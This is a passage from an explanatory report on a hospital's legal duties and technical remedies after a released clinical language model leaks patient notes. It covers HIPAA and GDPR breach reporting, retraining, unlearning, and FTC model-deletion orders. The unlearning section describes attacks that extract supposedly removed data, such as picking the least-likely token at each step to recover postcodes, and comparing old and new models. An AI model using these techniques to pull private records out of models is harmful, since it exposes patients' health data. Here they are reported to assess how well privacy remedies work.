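Most other recipients have no duties under this rule. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces similar requirements for vendors of personal health records, but a company that sells note-writing software usually isn't such a vendor. Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports that the FTC has also rescinded a policy that required health apps and smart devices to warn users of breaches.

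### Breach reports under the GDPR

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, accidental or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A hospital that published a model on purpose has a weak argument that no security failed, because it did not intend to publish a patient's note and its security duties also cover accidental disclosure.

Article 33 requires the hospital to report the breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It needn't report if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk, though it must still keep a record. Under the EDPB's guidance on breaches, a controller becomes aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. The hospital therefore has a short time to compare the passage with its notes before the 72 hours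 start. It can then report what it knows and add details later.

Article 34 requires the hospital to tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A named patient's diagnosis in a public file would normally count as high risk. If contacting each patient would take disproportionate effort, the hospital can make a public announcement instead.

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| When the period starts | When the hospital knew, or should have known | When the hospital became aware |
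| Notice to the regulator | Up to 60 days for 500 or more people; after the end of the year for fewer | 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely |
| Notice to patients | Up to 60 days, unless compromise is improbable | Without undue delay, if the risk is high |

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, which isn't law, would extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and require reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches.

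Version A can require a report in Europe even when it would require none in the United States. The hospital should report a leak of the trapeze artist's note, but not of a routine sentence that appears in thousands of notes. A distinctive passage that only the hospital can match to its records is a harder case. It may still be personal data for the hospital, but the risk to the patient could be low enough that the hospital only has to record the leak internally.

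Once others hold copies of the model, each controller must report breaches in its own processing. The hospital is responsible for the release. If a second clinic runs version B on its wards and a patient there receives a note containing a stranger's diagnosis, the clinic must assess and report that incident. A cloud company that hosts the model for the clinic must notify the clinic of a breach without undue delay.

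A clinic that has only stored the file may have suffered no breach, but after the researcher's finding it can hardly claim the file is anonymous. The law firm CMS warns in *When AI forgets to forget* (2026) that both providers and users of a leaking model could face legal claims under the UK GDPR.

### Withdrawal and retraining

The hospital should first take down the download page. HIPAA requires it to mitigate known harm from an unlawful disclosure as far as practicable, and leaving version B online would continue the disclosure.

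The hospital could then retrain the model without the patient's note. Retraining is too expensive for a large general-purpose model, as developers often say, but a hospital that adapted an existing model needs to repeat only the training on its own notes, starting from the same public model. This reliably removes the note's influence, provided the hospital also deletes any passages of it that were copied into other notes. It doesn't make the new model safe for other patients, because removing the most exposed records can expose others.

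For version B, removing one note would be a poor remedy anyway. The researcher found one patient, but the cause of the leak was training on 200,000 unaltered notes. The hospital would do better to clean all the notes before retraining.

### Whether unlearning removes the data

Machine unlearning alters a trained model and is meant to make it behave as if it had never trained on certain records. It takes less computation than retraining. Some methods only change the prompt or filter the output, so they don't protect a downloadable model, which people can run without those changes.

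Other methods adjust the parameters, but recent tests suggest that they often hide information rather than remove it. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to memorise the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. They tried to remove some of these details with five unlearning methods.

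After unlearning with one method, the model typically answered questions about the removed postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then chose the letter or digit that the model ranked least likely at each step, and recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. This worked because the unlearning had trained the model to avoid the right answer, which pushed each correct character towards the bottom of the ranking.

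The researchers had full access to the model and knew how it had been altered. Someone who downloads the hospital's file has the same access and could guess the method. But their technique would probably recover much less of a free-text story about a twin than of a postcode, which has a fixed format and few possible characters. It might work better where there are only a few possible answers, such as whether an HIV test was positive.

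Hu and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which forgotten text partly returned when researchers stored an altered model's parameters less precisely, as people routinely do to run models on smaller computers. Doing this recovered very little of the invented personal details. Discharge notes contain both running text and personal details.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, a 2026 paper, found that a simple linear method could still extract information about data from the internal representations of models altered to forget it. Models that retained more of this information tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct data.

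*REMEDI* (Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for hospitals. It tried four unlearning methods on models that predict ten common diagnoses from real patients' discharge summaries in the MIMIC-III dataset. Some runs removed between 64 and 512 randomly chosen records, as if individual patients had asked for deletion. Others removed records that closely resembled ones the model was supposed to keep. The researchers measured whether a membership test could still detect the removed records and whether the model still predicted well.

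Methods for making a trained model forget a patient's data showed a trade-off between forgetting and accuracy. They were also largely unsuited to models that predict several diagnoses at once, as hospital models often must. For example, diabetes and heart disease often occur together, so making a model forget one patient who had both can damage what it learned from other patients.

Proving that unlearning worked can also put the removed records at risk. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes a check in which the developer compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to the removed text. A much larger drop for that text than for text the developer kept is evidence of removal. But any measurable difference between removed records and others can also help an attacker identify the removed ones. None of the existing methods in the study did well at all four of forgetting,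 preserving the model's abilities, proving removal and resisting leakage.

The study assumes that the attacker can query only the new model. After an open release, an attacker may also have the old one and could compare the two models as the developer did. Someone with a copy of a patient's note could then learn that the hospital had removed it, perhaps because the patient complained. The same comparison could work after retraining.

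### Copies already downloaded

If outsiders use the model through the hospital's server, the hospital can replace the leaking version with a repaired one for everyone at once. If they downloaded it under an agreement, the hospital can tell each recipient to delete the file, but has to trust them to do so. If anyone could download it, the old file stays on strangers' computers, along with any versions they have adapted or passed on. Retraining and unlearning produce a new file but don't change those copies.

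A controller can't always retrieve data it has shared, and the GDPR allows for this. Under Article 19, a hospital that erases personal data must tell each recipient of the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the hospital made the data public, Article 17(2) also requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of the patient's erasure request. The hospital could post a warning where it offered the model and ask the model-sharing site to contact users who downloaded it.

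Such warnings may also draw attention to the old copies. The hospital can limit this by describing the kind of information at risk without publishing the prompt that extracts it. It still has to tell patients enough for them to protect themselves.

### Models trained unlawfully

A leak doesn't prove that the hospital trained the model unlawfully. Opinion 28/2024 explains what authorities can do if the hospital had no legal basis for the training.

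Data protection authorities can fine the hospital, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If erasing part of the dataset isn't possible, they can order the hospital to delete the whole dataset, the model, or both. The European Data Protection Board says that any such order must be proportionate, taking into account the risk to patients, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data and the feasibility of the remedy. An authority might therefore accept retraining instead of deletion. Patients can also request erasure of unlawfully processed data, and an authority can order erasure even if no patient asks.

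If the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training counts against the hospital when it relies on legitimate interests to keep using the model. A different clinic has to show that it made appropriate checks before using such a model, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a violation. Under the Opinion, these checks should be more thorough when the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. A clinic that adopts version B after the researcher's finding becomes public would find it hard to justify not checking.

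However, if the hospital trained the model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the EDPB says the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use. Nor does that violation make it unlawful for a clinic to enter its own patients' details into the model.

This could let a hospital benefit from breaking the law, since it would keep a useful model that it had no right to train. The Opinion partly addresses this by allowing authorities to impose corrective measures for the original training. It also requires evidence that the model is anonymous. With the unlearning methods tested so far, a hospital would find that hard to prove for version B. Anonymising its own file also wouldn't change the old copies that clinics still have.

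### The FTC's orders to delete models

The FTC has been stricter about how companies obtain data. In several settlements and orders, it has required them to delete models built on wrongly obtained data, whether or not anyone could extract that data from the model. The FTC could still order the deletion of a model that the EDPB would allow a clinic to use because it had become anonymous.

The first case, in 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data for political profiling. According to Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data. In 2021, the FTC gave the photo app company Everalbum 90 days to delete models it had developed from users' data.

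In the clearest health case, from 2022, the FTC alleged that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission. The data included the children's weight, food intake and physical activity. The companies had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. The violation was collecting the data, and the case didn't depend on a model leaking it.

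In its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC also required the company to tell third parties to delete models built from its customers' face images. A similar order could help get copies of a clinical model deleted, but only if someone knew who had them. The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices generally doesn't cover non-profit organisations, which run many American hospitals. The FTC could more easily act against a company that trained a model for such a hospital.

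The FTC now seems less willing to use this remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March that people view deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Neither that settlement nor a recent $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required anyone to delete data.

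Clarifai deleted the material even though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and nine days later told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).
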